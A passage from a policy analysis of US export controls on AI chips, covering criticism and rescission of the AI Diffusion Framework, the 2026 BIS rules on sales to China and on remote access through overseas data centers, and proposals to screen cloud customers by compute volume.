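- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, noted in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had reportedly made enough processor dies for a million Ascend 910Cs, despite sanctions.
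- The law firm Steptoe, in *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, put China's best chip four years behind America's and its total computing power at about a tenth.

A million 910Cs would be a large stock, but it would match the allocations of only about 16 of the roughly 143 countries Glueck counted in the middle group. Each chip performs 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 12,480. A million chips would therefore total about 12.5 billion TPP, or roughly 790,000 H100-equivalents.

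China was also unlikely to export many of its own chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. Chinese companies would hardly have paid smugglers for American chips if they'd had plenty of domestic ones.

There is less evidence for 2026. Anthropic cited a projection that China would invest $76 billion in its chip supply chain over 2025 and 2026, but still expected China to lag because export controls kept Chinese factories from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits. In Senate testimony in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) pointed out that Xi Jinping had conceded a shortage of "key core technologies".

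So the objection was weak as a forecast for the Framework's three years. It is stronger over a decade, roughly how long Huawei took to build its position in telecom. Microsoft also made a version that does not depend on Chinese supply in 2025. It wrote that customers in middle-group countries already worried that they would be unable to buy enough computing power later. That worry can drive customers away even if their country never reaches its cap.

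This objection concerned the ceilings. Buyers can allow time for an extra review, but they have to look for another supplier if they expect a refusal.

### Allies in the middle group

The Framework put ten members of the European Union (EU) on the list of allies and left out the other 17, including Poland, Austria, Greece and Portugal. On the day BIS issued the rule, two members of the European Commission objected in a *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. They wrote that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's own interest.

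Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule divided the single market, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Under the headquarters test, a German company could have bought chips for a data center in Frankfurt without a volume limit, but a Polish company running a neighboring data center under the same EU law could not. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents European technology companies, objected that the rule also treated NATO members unequally.

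India and Israel also complained, according to *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Glueck mocked the rule for placing Israel in the same group as Yemen. He also noted that Poland and Switzerland were among the 20 allies in the December draft but were missing from the final list of 18. BIS's stated criteria were anti-diversion measures and shared interests, and neither country seems likely to have changed on those points in a few weeks.

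Microsoft reported that Poland's leaders were asking why they had been "relegated to Tier Two status". Microsoft had a stake in Poland's status because it had just announced a $700 million expansion of its data centers there.

The Carnegie Endowment supported a tiered rule but wanted the favored group to include the whole EU, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland, because these countries posed little risk of smuggling. It also criticized BIS for not offering middle-group countries a way to join the favored group. It thought a visible path would give the United States more leverage and make the policy look less like a permanent exclusion of poorer countries.

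These complaints were about how the Framework sorted countries, and BIS could have met most of them by lengthening the list without changing the volume tiers. But the ceilings made it matter more whether a country was on the list. If being in the middle group had meant only more paperwork for large orders, Poland would have had less reason to protest.

### Percentages and paperwork

Cloud companies objected to the conditions for universal validated status, especially the limits on where they could put their chips. Glueck called these limits the "50/25/7 percent" rule. His best argument was that the danger of having a given number of chips in a country doesn't depend on what their owner does elsewhere. Under the percentages, a company that installed more chips for video games in the United States would have been allowed to send more chips to India.

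He overstated the effect on smaller countries. He divided 25 by 7 and concluded that the limits shrank the middle group to three and a half countries and left most of the others with nothing. But 7% was the maximum for any one country, and a company could have spread its 25% over as many countries as it liked.

The percentages make more sense as a way to keep data centers in the United States than as a measure of danger. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked the Trump administration to keep that aim in any replacement, so that companies would have reasons to keep most of their computing power for training frontier models in the United States. Anthropic argued that without controls, AI infrastructure would move abroad as chipmaking did when the US share of world semiconductor production fell from 40% in 1990 to 12%. CSIS expected data centers to move to places with cheap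 power and generous incentives, including some poorly aligned with the United States.

The Carnegie Endowment would have dropped the 7% limit for each country because it thought this added little security beyond the 25% limit and the other safeguards. It would have kept a requirement that US cloud companies build mostly in the United States.

Glueck also objected to FedRAMP High, the US government security standard that validated data centers had to follow. He called it costly and unsuited to commercial data, and pointed out that one of its controls requires data centers to be under US jurisdiction. If that control applied, no site in Brazil or Germany could have qualified. BIS can't have intended this, because validated status existed for foreign sites and the rule required only security consistent with FedRAMP High. But a company about to spend millions on compliance would have wanted BIS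 to confirm in writing that the control didn't apply.

Microsoft, by contrast, praised the rules on secure data centers and chip diversion. It mainly asked the Trump administration to remove the "quantitative caps" and the second tier, and to give the Commerce Department more resources. This position suited its business. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, so it could spread the cost of security over far more chips than a small competitor could.

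The complaint about paperwork is relevant to screening, unlike the first two objections, because closer checks always take someone's time and money. Glueck and Microsoft disagreed about whether that burden was reasonable.

### Lack of consultation

BIS issued the Framework a week before a change of president and asked for comments only afterward. SIA's president, John Neuffer, said it was being "rushed out the door" without meaningful input from industry. The National Foreign Trade Council and other business groups wrote to President Biden on the day of release, complaining that BIS had skipped both a proposed rule and consultation with companies and academics (NFTC (2025)). The Computer & Communications Industry Association and four other trade bodies had sent a warning letter in December (CCIA (2025)). Nvidia said the government had drafted the rule in secret.

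Glueck wrote that there had been no consultation or comment period. He was wrong about the comment period, since anyone could comment for four months after publication. Companies had also seen drafts, since Glueck attacked one in December. The drafts he described gave companies 60 days to comply, while the published rule gave them 120, so BIS may have responded to some of the criticism. But a leaked draft is a poor substitute for a formal proposal, because BIS has no duty to answer comments on it.

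Defenders could reply that the government consulted internally. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), described the rule as the product of "a broad interagency process". Secrecy can also be useful, because buyers who learn of a coming restriction may stockpile. In its docket comment, *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), CNAS warned that even short pauses in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. But this justification for secrecy is weak here, since BIS gave buyers in countries like Brazil four months to keep importing chips without a license.

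The objection was not about volume tiers as such, but the haste probably made them worse. With more time, exporters' lawyers would likely have noticed that BIS had left the small-purchase exception out of section 740.2, or that it had asked for chip counts at German data centers but not Indian ones.

### The choice of numbers

Glueck described the allocations as "seemingly picked from thin air" or from think tanks such as RAND. BIS had indeed published no calculation for them, but he was wrong to say the same of TPP, which BIS had been using to control chips since 2023. ArentFox Schiff expected the uniform country allocation to be a "compliance nightmare" for both BIS and exporters.

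Critics disagreed about whether the numbers were too low or too high. Glueck, writing about the draft, called the allowance for small purchases "almost meaningless" because it was so low. The Carnegie Endowment thought the final allowance of 1,700 H100s was too high. It suggested about 300, doubling each year for three years, but gave no calculation for that number either. Its proposed allowance would have reached 2,400, above the level it criticized.

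The Carnegie Endowment was more persuasive on the country allocation. It thought 50,000 H100s would be enough for much of the commercial use in most countries, since most data centers contain far fewer, but it expected India to reach the limit quickly. BIS could have fixed that by raising India's allocation.

This objection applies to every numerical rule, including one that only screens, but BIS does much less damage by setting a screening threshold too low than by setting a ceiling too low. A harmless buyer has to fill in a form and wait, rather than go without chips.

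### The case for the Framework

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said the policy would protect national security and build a trusted technology ecosystem without stifling innovation, as reported in Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. Defenders outside government started from the claim that AI progress depends on computing power and that the United States controls most of the supply. Lennart Heim of RAND had described the Framework as a way to turn that control into influence over how AI spreads.

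Anthropic cited Epoch AI's finding that since late 2021 American developers had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese developers about threefold. Over three years, those rates would multiply American training compute by 125 and Chinese by 27. IAPS noted that only three of the 29 known models trained at the scale of GPT-4 were Chinese as of January 2025. Each took its figures as evidence that export controls on China were working, though other causes could have contributed.

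The two sides drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had just impressed the industry. Glueck argued that R1 proved developers could build good models on weaker chips, so restrictions would only drive customers away from American companies. Anthropic quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who called the embargo on advanced chips the company's main constraint and said that Chinese developers needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results. These claims are compatible, because a skilled developer can build a good model with weaker chips and would still benefit from more computing power.

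The argument for capping Brazil or Poland depended on smuggling, since evidence that controls on China worked does not show that caps on other countries were needed. The Carnegie Endowment reported that the United States extended its controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly to stop diversion to China, and that smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. It predicted that controls there would push the trade to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. A worldwide rule would have ended the need to extend controls one region at a time.

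A single rule would also have saved officials from negotiating with each country separately. The Biden administration had needed months to help arrange one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and had failed to reach a wider agreement with the Emirati government. The Carnegie Endowment doubted that the State and Commerce Departments could handle dozens of such negotiations along with thousands of license applications.

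Some defenders of the Framework wanted it changed. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, asked for it to be preserved and strengthened. IAPS, which expected a "streamlined successor", warned that complicated rules could harm legitimate trade. CNAS supported the Framework's aims but acknowledged that its complexity had worried US partners. CNAS wanted to keep something like caps for the countries it considered able to overtake the United States in AI, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and to let small quantities of chips flow easily everywhere else.

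CNAS also suggested that if the administration dropped the controls on model weights, it should require cloud companies to check the identity of customers using enough computing power to train a frontier model. This would have screened customers by the volume of compute they used, without limiting that volume.

### What the critics would have kept

Some of the sharpest critics were willing to accept a version of that idea. In his January post, Glueck argued that data centers able to train frontier models are too large to hide. He proposed that the government regulate only "these very large implementations," after finding out who controls them and who their customers are. Microsoft wanted to keep the restrictions on how customers used its data centers.

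Nvidia made no such offer. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, said the rule would do nothing for security and would control technology already found in gaming PCs. The claim about gaming PCs was misleading, because for most of the world BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centers. Nvidia sold the chips, so any rule that slowed purchases would have reduced its revenue. In a comment of 15 April, SIA called the rule flawed and asked BIS to "rethink" it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

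Critics therefore argued publicly much more against ceilings and country groups than against closer checks on large buyers. This is only moderately encouraging for volume screening, because a company can easily praise a milder rule while it fights a stricter one. Oracle and Microsoft might have found new objections if BIS had proposed their preferred version. Glueck also complained that the reporting duties for validated data centers were too heavy for many countries to accept, and he supported screening only for the very largest sites.

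### The withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the Framework and replace it later. Its reasons, given in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), were that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule.

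The first two reasons resemble the companies' complaints, and the third resembles those of foreign governments. BIS did not criticize volume thresholds or say the numbers were wrong. Its announcement doesn't show which objection mattered most, or whether any was decisive. Kessler presented the decision as a rejection of the previous administration's AI policy, and a new administration might have dropped the rule even if industry had been content.

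BIS published three sets of guidance the same day. One warned companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. The other two covered the use of American chips for Chinese AI models and ways to detect diversion. If foreign buyers might turn to Huawei, warning them about its chips was a more direct way to discourage them than removing the caps.

BIS then left the Framework's text in the regulations for eighteen months. It had listed a rule titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" in the government's spring 2025 agenda, but did not issue one until November 2026. The delay was a problem because the Framework had restated some older controls as well as adding new ones. Morrison Foerster noted that companies could not be sure which of the restated controls still applied.

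The most serious doubt was about Chinese-owned companies outside China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that a gap in the rules might have let them buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a license until BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026. Trump administration officials denied the gap had ever existed.

### What remained after November 2026

BIS removed most of the Framework's text on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This ended the worldwide license requirement, on which the country allocations depended, and the control on AI model weights. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) had listed three new license exceptions. BIS kept the one for manufacturing and removed the small-purchase allowance and the exception for listed allies.

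BIS issued the new rule through the same procedure that critics had condemned in January 2025. It was also an interim final rule, and it took effect on the day of publication, with 60 days for comments afterward.

The surviving exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, is still useful wherever a license is required, because a chip may cross several borders before anyone installs it in a data center.

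BIS also kept the Framework's change to the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. That rule depends partly on a chip's destination, and the Framework had extended it to every destination. If BIS had reversed the change, a chip made in Taiwan and sold to a data center in Chile could have fallen outside BIS's authority. BIS needs that authority for the new rule's main control, which covers data centers anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China.

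## What volume thresholds did later US rules use?

BIS issued two rules in 2026 that limit AI chips by volume. In January it capped sales of certain chips to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. In November it required a license to supply chips to data centers that rent more than 12,000,000 TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The November rule is closer than the Framework to screening by compute volume, because exceeding its threshold leads to a review and BIS set no fixed quantity above which it would refuse a license.

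### The January 2026 limit on sales to China

In the January rule, BIS offered case-by-case review for chips bound for China and Macau if they had less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 qualified, but its newer B200 was too powerful.

The exporter had to show that the total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau would be no more than 50% of the total for the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States. The count began when the product first went on sale to US customers. If those customers had received 1,000,000 H200s, Chinese buyers could have received 500,000, or about 7.9 billion TPP. That is ten times what BIS would have licensed to Poland through 2027 under the Framework.

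BIS wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and to protect the chip supply for American customers. The limit therefore had little to do with the risk posed by any one buyer. A single Chinese company could have bought the whole permitted quantity, and an order for 100 chips faced the same conditions as one for 100,000.

The limit was a share of each product's US sales, so it would rise only as long as Americans kept buying that product. The allowance for the H200 would stop growing once US customers had moved on to newer chips. The percentage limits for UVEU companies would have held up better over time, because they covered all of a company's advanced chips.

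The calculation also required figures that some exporters would not have had. Nvidia knows roughly how many H200s it has sold, but a server maker applying for a license would have needed Nvidia's totals as well as its own.

BIS also required the exporter to describe how the buyer would check its customers' identities and prevent prohibited users from renting the chips. The exporter had to list any intended remote users located or headquartered in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS did not ask how much computing power each of these users would rent.

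The rule treated Chinese companies better at home than abroad. BIS would review applications to send H200s to a company in Shanghai case by case, but it kept the presumption of denial for exports to that company's subsidiary in Malaysia. The subsidiary could easily rent the same chips from a Malaysian data center instead.

### Chinese companies' use of rented chips

BIS had long accepted that renting computing power was not an export. It advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the EAR, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer who logs in to a remote data center receives no chip and usually no controlled software.

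*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had exposed the gap. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not include these rented chips.

*New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (Tom's Hardware) described the planned rule as a "cut-down AI diffusion rule". The rule that BIS released on 16 November has only one volume threshold for data centers and no country caps.

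In the rule, BIS wrote "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", following an executive order on terminology, so "SI semiconductors" are the same chips as before.

### How section 744.24 works

BIS put the new control in section 744.24 of the EAR. It attached the license requirement to the chips, which it already regulated, and not to the rental itself. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing BIS's old position on cloud computing without abandoning it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is less exact but captures the practical effect.

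A company needs a license to export or reexport advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it has "knowledge" that all of the following are true:

1. The chips are for use in a data center, in whatever country.
2. The data center will give access to its computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5.
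3. The computing power provided in this way will exceed 12,000,000 TPP at that data center, or across a group of linked data centers.
4. The customer will use it for something other than a commercial recommender system.

The control covers the computers and circuit boards in entry 4A090 and the chips in entry 3A090, except separate high-bandwidth memory. It also covers some equipment from other entries, along with related software and technology.

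Under the EAR, a company that is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it. BIS can infer that awareness if the company ignored facts it knew or deliberately avoided finding out. A server maker therefore can't protect itself by never asking a data center who its tenants are. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether persons in the embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control them.

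The new restrictions depend on the customer's nationality, not the data center's location. They apply to a data center in Norway or Japan just as they do to one in Malaysia, if it rents enough computing power to Chinese companies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, incorrectly describes them as applying to data centers in countries under a US arms embargo.

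The control doesn't seem to cover data centers inside the United States. BIS described it as covering "overseas data centers", and a company that buys chips in the United States and installs them in Virginia doesn't export, reexport or transfer them within a foreign country. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 1,000 H100s there without anyone needing a license under section 744.24.

Linked data centers count together toward the threshold, so an operator can't avoid it just by dividing its chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that facilities are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator has two sites near Kuala Lumpur and rents 500 H100s at each to Chinese companies. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is about 15.8 million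 TPP, and the operator's suppliers need a license.

Large cloud companies connect most of their data centers in some way, so a lot depends on how closely BIS thinks two sites must work together. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

BIS exempted recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show each customer, because it thought they did not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is likely to be valuable to large Chinese shopping and video companies with customers abroad. It may also be hard to police, because a chip used to rank videos can also train a language model, and the data center's operator may find it hard to tell the difference from outside.

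Under case-by-case review, BIS starts from neither approval nor denial. It is therefore more open to a Malaysian data center that wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company than it would be to the Chinese company buying them for its own site in Malaysia. BIS may see some value in leaving the chips with an independent owner who can cut off access.

BIS also closed a common way around US jurisdiction. The EAR normally exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled US content. According to Morrison Foerster, companies can't rely on this "de minimis" exemption if they know the chips are for a use covered by section 744.24. In that case, a server built in Taiwan is still subject to the control even if US chips make up only part of its value.

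### One tenant or all tenants together?

The rule could let each Chinese customer rent up to 12,000,000 TPP, or it could make all such customers in a data center share that amount. BIS's preamble to the rule supports both readings. It describes the control as covering data centers that provide significant computing power to "an entity" based in an embargoed country, but elsewhere it refers to significant volumes for "companies" based there.

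The law firms' summaries differ in the same way. Wiley refers to providing "an entity" with computing power above the threshold, which suggests that each customer is counted separately. Morrison Foerster refers to a data center that provides that much computing power to "companies", and it names the method of aggregation as a key issue for public comments.

Suppose a data center in Malaysia has three Chinese-owned tenants with different parent companies, and each rents 300 H100s:

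| Method of counting | TPP | Over 12,000,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Each tenant separately | 4,749,600 | No |
| All three tenants together | 14,248,800 | Yes, by about 19% |

If BIS counts each tenant separately, the data center could take on a fourth and fifth tenant on the same terms. If it counts them together, the first two tenants use 9,499,200 TPP, which leaves room for only 157 more H100s. The third tenant would then have to rent about half what it wanted, use an unlinked data center, or wait for a license.

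The choice of method matters less with newer chips. Three hundred GB300s have a combined TPP of 18,000,000, so a single tenant with that many would exceed the threshold under either method.

Counting all the tenants together is probably the better reading. BIS called the total an "aggregate", and it added up computing power across linked data centers to measure what an operator provides as a whole. Counting each tenant separately would also be easy to exploit, because a Chinese group could rent through several subsidiaries. BIS could have prevented this by treating companies with the same ultimate parent as one customer, as it did for the Framework's small-purchase exception. The phrase "an entity" is weak evidence for counting tenants separately, since lawyers often use the singular to include the plural. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator would count all its covered tenants together.

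The rule's parts overlap in this example. Malaysia is one of five countries where BIS now requires a license for advanced chips, regardless of who the tenants are. If a Malaysian company owns the data center, its suppliers need a license for new chips even if it has no Chinese customers. The country requirement doesn't apply to a data center owned by a US company, but section 744.24 still does.

### Later changes and existing customers

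Under the Framework, sellers and buyers mostly dealt with the limits at the time of sale. A data center's customers can change every week, so BIS also covered what happens after the chips arrive. If a data center starts providing computing power above the threshold to covered companies, its owner, its operator, or whoever else makes the transfer needs a license. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original export.

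Suppose the chips in the Malaysian example arrived in 2025 and the third tenant signs its contract in December 2026. If BIS counts the tenants together, the operator needs a license before giving that tenant access, even though no chips have moved since they arrived.

BIS gave existing services 90 days to obtain a license. A data center that was already above the threshold on 19 November 2026 must have one by 17 February 2027 to continue, or "face future export restrictions". As written, the rule requires the license itself by that date, not just an application, so operators depend on how quickly BIS processes applications. A separate provision gives sellers until 21 December to complete qualifying shipments that were already on the way.

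The threat of future restrictions is an unusual sanction. BIS may have chosen it because an operator that only continues an existing service makes no new export or transfer for BIS to punish. The threat would be weaker against an operator that never needs another American chip, though most large operators need new chips regularly.

The demand was also a sharp change for operators. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had told bona fide data center operators in guidance of 31 May 2026 that they did not have to stop ongoing activity if they otherwise complied with the EAR. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's new statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

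### Five countries without caps

The second main part of the rule now requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

All five buyers were in the Framework's middle group. The new rule has no country allocation and no allowance for small purchases. It is stricter than the Framework for a Brazilian university that wants 200 H100s, because the university's supplier now has to apply for a license. It could be more generous for the three Brazilian firms that wanted 60,000 H100s between them, since BIS can approve all three orders without counting them against a national total. A Polish company in the same position no longer needs a license unless it rents too much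 computing power to covered companies.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, so a US cloud company can build in Malaysia without the 7% limit it would have faced as a UVEU company. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that these exempt companies must file monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster says the duty to report falls on whoever supplies the chips.

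BIS also warned that if governments tolerate evasion, it might restrict imports from their countries, require licenses for more chip exports, or blacklist the companies involved. The new rule relies more on threats than the Framework did, under which BIS had offered governments a larger allocation in return for security assurances.

### How the rule differs from the Framework

| | The Framework | The remote-access rule |
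|---|---|---|
| Who is counted | Chip buyers, or all licensed buyers in a country | Customers based in Country Group D:5 or Macau |
| What is counted | TPP of chips bought, licensed or owned | TPP that a data center provides to those customers |
| Where the total is taken | Across all sellers, a whole country or a whole company | At one data center or a linked group |
| Volume levels | Several, from small purchases to validated companies | One |
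| What happens above the level | A license, advance approval or refusal, depending on the route | Case-by-case license review |
| Fixed ceiling | Yes, for the middle group | No |
| Who does the checking | Buyers certify their own totals; BIS reviews licenses and validated companies | Chip sellers and data centers investigate customers; BIS reviews licenses |

Under the Framework, no seller could see the total that a small buyer had bought. Under the remote-access rule, a data center's operator can see the site's total, but no one adds up what a customer rents from different providers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centers without anyone needing a license, if the sites were not linked and had few other Chinese tenants. It would then have 7,000 H100s, more than nine times the threshold.

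Chips spread over ten sites are better suited to running a finished model than to training a large one, because each site can answer its own share of users' requests. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's view that Chinese developers may move their training to China and continue to run models abroad, which would fit this weakness in the threshold.

Under the new rule, private companies also have to investigate more. The Framework's small-purchase exception let the seller rely largely on the buyer's signed certificate. A seller now has to consider the data center's present and future tenants, who owns them and how much they will rent. The data center's operator is better placed to answer those questions, but it earns money from the tenants it is supposed to investigate.

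Having one level instead of several makes the rule simpler but gives BIS less room to match its scrutiny to the size of the order. License applications for 800 H100s and for 80,000 go through the same case-by-case review, though BIS can look harder at the larger one, as it could have with large orders under the Framework's country allocations.

### The choice of 12,000,000 TPP

BIS justified the level by saying that such computing power can be used to train or run advanced AI models, which it connected to risks such as more effective weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. This is a reason to have a threshold, but it would justify setting one at 5,000,000 or 50,000,000 TPP about as well.

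The threshold is less than half the Framework's yearly allowance for small purchases, an amount BIS had already considered too small for training the most advanced models. The two figures may be consistent, because the allowance was for buyers outside the embargoed countries and the threshold is for customers inside those countries or owned from there.

12,000,000 TPP is a very low limit on training. Under the same assumptions as for the Framework's limits, a 90-day run would reach about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, and reaching the Framework's line of 10^26 would take more than ten years. Developers can do useful work with far fewer operations, including fine-tuning an existing model, but the threshold would cover many customers who are far from the frontier.

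The threshold is a fairly loose limit on running models. It permits up to 757 H100s, enough for 94 eight-chip servers. Many open-weight models fit on one or two such servers, so a Chinese company could serve a considerable number of users from one data center without a license.

The threshold equals 333 B200s or exactly 200 GB300s, both newer chips. BIS may have started from 200 of Nvidia's recent chips, but the match could be a coincidence because 12,000,000 is divisible by many numbers. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so two full racks fall below the threshold and three exceed it. The threshold would equal 96 of the chips that CSIS projected for 2027.

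### First reactions

Supporters in Congress welcomed the rule at once. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar said China had been exploiting such loopholes for years. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the next day, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026), published by CSIS the day before the rule took effect, discusses the consequences for industry and for competition with China.

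Some early criticism concerned who had written the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The officials who will have to interpret "linked data centers" and "an entity" may not have chosen those words, though the remark is not a criticism of the threshold itself.

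The first figure for the rule's commercial effect came from SemiAnalysis. By 5 December, it was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If the figure is roughly right, Chinese demand for rented chips abroad was large. But the count is early and combines canceled contracts with delayed ones, some of which may go ahead if BIS grants licenses. The timing also doesn't prove that the rule caused every delay.

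The law firm Morrison Foerster advised data center operators, cloud companies and chip designers to review their customer checks and contracts promptly, and to consider asking BIS to change or clarify the threshold. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing providers need their licenses. Operators like the Malaysian one may therefore have to decide how to count their tenants before BIS answers.

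## What carries over from chip sales to cloud customers?

In the Framework, BIS set volume limits for companies that bought chips but not for the customers who rented computing power from them. The Framework's few provisions on infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent computing capacity to run their own software, depended mainly on where the customer was based and what it was training. Tiering cloud customers by volume therefore requires adapting the rules for chip sales, and some of those rules adapt much better than others.

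### What the Framework required of cloud providers

The EAR include a list of "red flags", warning signs that should prompt an exporter to ask questions before going ahead. According to AGORA's copy of the Framework, BIS added red flag 28 for cases where a cloud provider helped a company based outside the listed allied countries train a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations.

BIS worried more about the finished model than the rented chips. The customer could easily send the model's weights to a country where that export needed a license, and the provider might then have aided and abetted a violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one.

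To use the chip exception for allies, buyers in listed allied countries also had to promise not to rent chips to such companies for this kind of training without BIS's permission. A German cloud company could have rented 20,000 H100s to an Indian customer that wanted to run a finished model, but it would have needed permission before the customer trained a frontier model on the same machines. Validated companies faced a similar ban. BIS said it would restrict how they rented out chips for running models only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States.

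BIS also asked about cloud users in the notifications that sellers had to file at least 25 days before shipping certain less restricted chips to Macau and Country Group D:5. The seller had to state whether the chips would go into a cluster, what the cluster's total TPP would be, and whether outside parties would use the cluster, for example through a cloud service. These questions came closest to combining volume with rented access, but the TPP was for the whole cluster, so BIS would not have learned any one customer's share.

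The red flag and the training bans both relied on entry 4E091, the control on model weights. BIS removed that entry in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reported, so the red flag and the bans no longer apply to anything.

### Earlier proposals to check customers by compute

Researchers had proposed screening cloud customers by compute before BIS wrote the Framework. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommended that providers check large customers much as banks do. The checks would start at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the leading models, and would reach only a handful of developers. Providers would calculate each customer's compute from the chip-hours on its bills. They might send warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off a customer that reached it without passing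 the checks.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider role for cloud providers. Besides securing their data centers and keeping records, providers would verify some of what customers tell regulators and deny computing power to customers who break the rules.

The United States has adopted neither scheme. The Commerce Department included part of the idea in a rule it proposed in January 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). US cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, and of anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer, before opening an account. The requirement would have applied regardless of compute volume, even to free trials.

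That was reasonable for the rule's original purpose, because a hacker may need only one rented server. The proposal was based on a 2021 executive order about malicious cyber activity as well as President Biden's 2023 order on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024).

Compute mattered only for a separate reporting duty. A provider would have had 15 days to tell Commerce about any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, expected dates, type of chip and security measures for the model's weights. Commerce planned to define in later rules which models counted.

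The i2Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, objected that Commerce had ignored "market realities" about who has access to customer information. It also wanted clearer standards for "risk-based" identity checks.

Commerce is not known to have finished the rule, and AGORA lists it as proposed. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but not the 2021 order behind the identity checks. The closest rule in force is the remote-access rule of November 2026, which covers only customers based in China and other embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security described that rule as aligning remote access with the controls on physical shipments. Treating the two alike makes sense because a rented H100 calculates as fast as an owned one, but renting differs from buying in ways that affect how a volume limit works.

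### Buying chips and renting chip-hours

A company that buys chips usually keeps them for years, while a cloud customer may rent thousands one week and none the next. According to Heim and colleagues, providers bill some machines by the second or the hour and reserve others for days or months. A regulator therefore needs to know both how many chips a customer rented and for how long.

Suppose a customer rents 760 H100s, about the number at the remote-access rule's threshold, for a year:

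760 × 365 × 24 = 6,657,600 chip-hours

Another customer wants the same number of chip-hours within 40 days:

6,657,600 ÷ (40 × 24) = 6,935 H100s

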